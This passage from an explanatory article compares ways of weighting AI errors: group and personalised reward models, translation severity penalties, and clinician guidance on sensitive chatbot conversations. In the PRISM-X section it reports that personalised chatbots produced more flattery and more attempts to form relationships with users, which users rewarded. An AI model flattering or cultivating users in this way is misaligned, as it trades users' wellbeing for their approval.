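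The method also works less well when the minority is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the experiments with different group sizes and found that the minority had to make up at least about 20% of the annotators for the method to serve it roughly as well as the majority. A separate reward model for a small group has few choices to learn from. *MPO* (2025) adds that training can be unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

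Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning shared features from everyone's choices and using each group's own choices only to estimate how much each feature matters to that group. They tested this on film reviews and maths answers, again with simulated groups.

| Minority's average score | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared features | With the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% minority | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
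| Film reviews, 20% minority | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Maths answers, 5% minority | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Maths answers, 20% minority | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Sharing helped small minorities most. On the maths task, it did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%. The simulated groups had a preference in common, such as for correct answers. The method would probably help less with a harm that only the minority recognises, because the other annotators' choices would contain little information about it.

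Raising the lowest reward also doesn't weigh the size of a loss against other people's gains. In the example of 95 people who gain 1 unit from output A and five who lose 50, the method would choose B, the better output, if B counts as zero for both groups. But it would also choose B if the five lost only a tenth of a unit each, although A would then be much better on average. The result also depends on treating B as zero. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so somebody has to choose where each group's scale starts.

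### A reward for each person

Developers can go further and learn a separate reward for each user. Gârbacea argues for doing this within safety limits that apply to everyone, because a model trained on an average user may suit nobody well.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised chatbots on 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned from each person's own ratings. A third method left the model unchanged but described the user to it in a prompt. Participants compared the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

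| Version | Chosen as the best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Original model with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group, and personal data added only about 1.5 points. Both trained versions also produced more flattery and more attempts to form a relationship with users, which users rewarded. Personalising a reward doesn't solve the problem of users who approve of answers that harm them, and may make it worse by giving those users more influence over the answers they get.

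Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Even after reading the participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite version only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The favourites implied by participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, which also relied on simulated preferences.

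Few people give enough feedback to cover rare contexts. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports a median of 7 comparisons per user in one dataset and 22 in another. If a context comes up once in 1,000 comparisons, a user who makes 22 has about a 2% chance of meeting it. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that needs only three of a user's past choices. This makes the model easier to use, but those choices can't reveal a preference they don't involve.

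To manage with little data, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposes building each user's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared ones. The system learns each user's weights. But if every shared reward gives "Malcolm Ten" and "Malcolm X" the same score, every user's reward will also score them the same, whatever the weights.

Larger reward models aren't necessarily better at judging personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters was correct in 66% to 75% of cases, depending on the subject, while a model with 20 billion from the same family was correct in 63% to 67%.

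Even a perfect personal reward covers only the person it belongs to. To protect a third party such as Ashley MacIsaac, someone has to write one of the shared limits that Gârbacea recommends.

### Severity weights in translation

Translation has long had written rules about which errors matter most. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, a reviewer marks each error and rates its severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the scheme, gives default penalties of 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a severe one, which others call critical.

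The penalties for translation errors differ between organisations. The European Parliament uses 50, 150 and 1,500 for minor, major and critical errors, so a critical error counts as much as 30 minor ones. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) used 1, 5 and 10. These choices can change which translation scores better. If one translation has a single critical error and another has 12 minor ones, the first is worse under the Parliament's penalties (1,500 against 600) but better under the paper's (10 against 12).

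| Penalties for minor, major and critical errors | One critical error | 12 minor errors | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 25 | 12 | The one with 12 minor errors |
| 50, 150, 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 | The one with 12 minor errors |
| 1, 5, 10 | 10 | 12 | The one with a critical error |

The 2024 study used weights of 1, 5 and 10 because they gave the most stable rankings of the four sets tested. That stability isn't evidence that a critical error does ten times as much harm as a minor one.

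*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the critical category because its definition often depends on the context, and the researchers expected people to disagree about which errors were major and which were critical. They used a penalty of 25 only for text too garbled to mark error by error. Dropping the category probably made the ratings more consistent, but a wrong drug dose would then count the same as any other major error.

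Both approaches are still in use. *LQM* (2026) keeps penalties of 1, 5 and 25. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings, so its worst error counts only four times as much as its mildest. Developers can also train models on such judgments, as *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) proposes.

A general severity rule can apply to new mistakes. A reviewer who sees a new medical term rendered as a different drug can recognise a critical error without having that drug on a list. But the rule covers only the kinds of harm its writers had in mind. The European Parliament defines a minor error as one that doesn't affect whether people can use or understand the text. Under that definition, "Malcolm Ten" would probably be a minor error, no matter how insulting it was.

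### Clinicians' guidance on rare conversations

OpenAI used expert judgment for some of ChatGPT's rarest and most serious conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's responses and advised the company. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, had outside experts review them, and used them to train and test an update to GPT-5.

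| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in undesired responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Drop in undesired responses in experts' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
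| Desired responses in automated tests, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Desired responses in automated tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

These are OpenAI's estimates, and the categories overlap. The suicide figure, 0.15% of weekly users or 1,500 in every million, covers users who explicitly mention possible plans or intent.

The experts' ratings are the most independent evidence of improvement, because the automated tests judge the model by the same guides that OpenAI used to train it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. The tests therefore make the older model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Undesired responses fell sharply in real use, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates themselves, so it's unclear how many remain.

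Rare conversations are also hard to find. Suppose a detector catches 99% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 100 messages in a million had these signs, it would find 99 of them but also flag about 1,000 others, so only about 9% of its alerts would be right. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

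Clinicians can judge consequences that a user's thumbs-up leaves out, such as whether an answer reinforces a delusion. But clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other about whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings also don't show how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another, such as how many unneeded referrals to a crisis line are as bad as one missed sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI has said it will include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard safety tests for future models.

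### Who is asked and who decides

The methods differ in whose judgment they use and in what they record.

| Method | People asked | Size of a cost | New contexts | Who settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric elicitation | Anyone who can compare error counts | A ratio | Only errors that somebody counts separately | Whoever combines the ratios |
| Jury learning | Annotators, including any from affected groups | A rating from 0 to 4 | Predictions of jurors' reactions | The developer who assigns the seats |
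| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotators, sorted by their choices | Poorly recorded | Predictions from each group's other choices | A rule that favours the lowest reward |
| Personalised rewards | Users | Poorly recorded | Predictions from a few past choices | Nobody, if users want different things |
| Severity weights | Reviewers and the authors of the scale | A few fixed steps | Any error whose harm a reviewer recognises | The authors of the scale |
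| Clinicians' guidance | Clinicians | Not recorded | Cases that fit a written category | The company |

A developer can combine these methods. For example, clinicians could define what counts as a missed sign of suicidal intent and what counts as an unneeded referral. People who have been through such a crisis could then judge which of two sets of error counts is worse. OpenAI estimates that about 500 in a million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose one version of a chatbot misses 100 of these and makes 5,000 unneeded referrals, while another misses 50 and makes 15,000. Someone who prefers the second version thinks a missed sign is more than 200 times as bad as an unneeded referral.

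Former patients might give a different ratio from clinicians, or from users who find repeated referrals intrusive. Some of the people at greatest risk may be unwilling or too ill to take part. The company would have to decide how much weight to give each group's answers, and whether clinicians or relatives should answer for those who don't take part.
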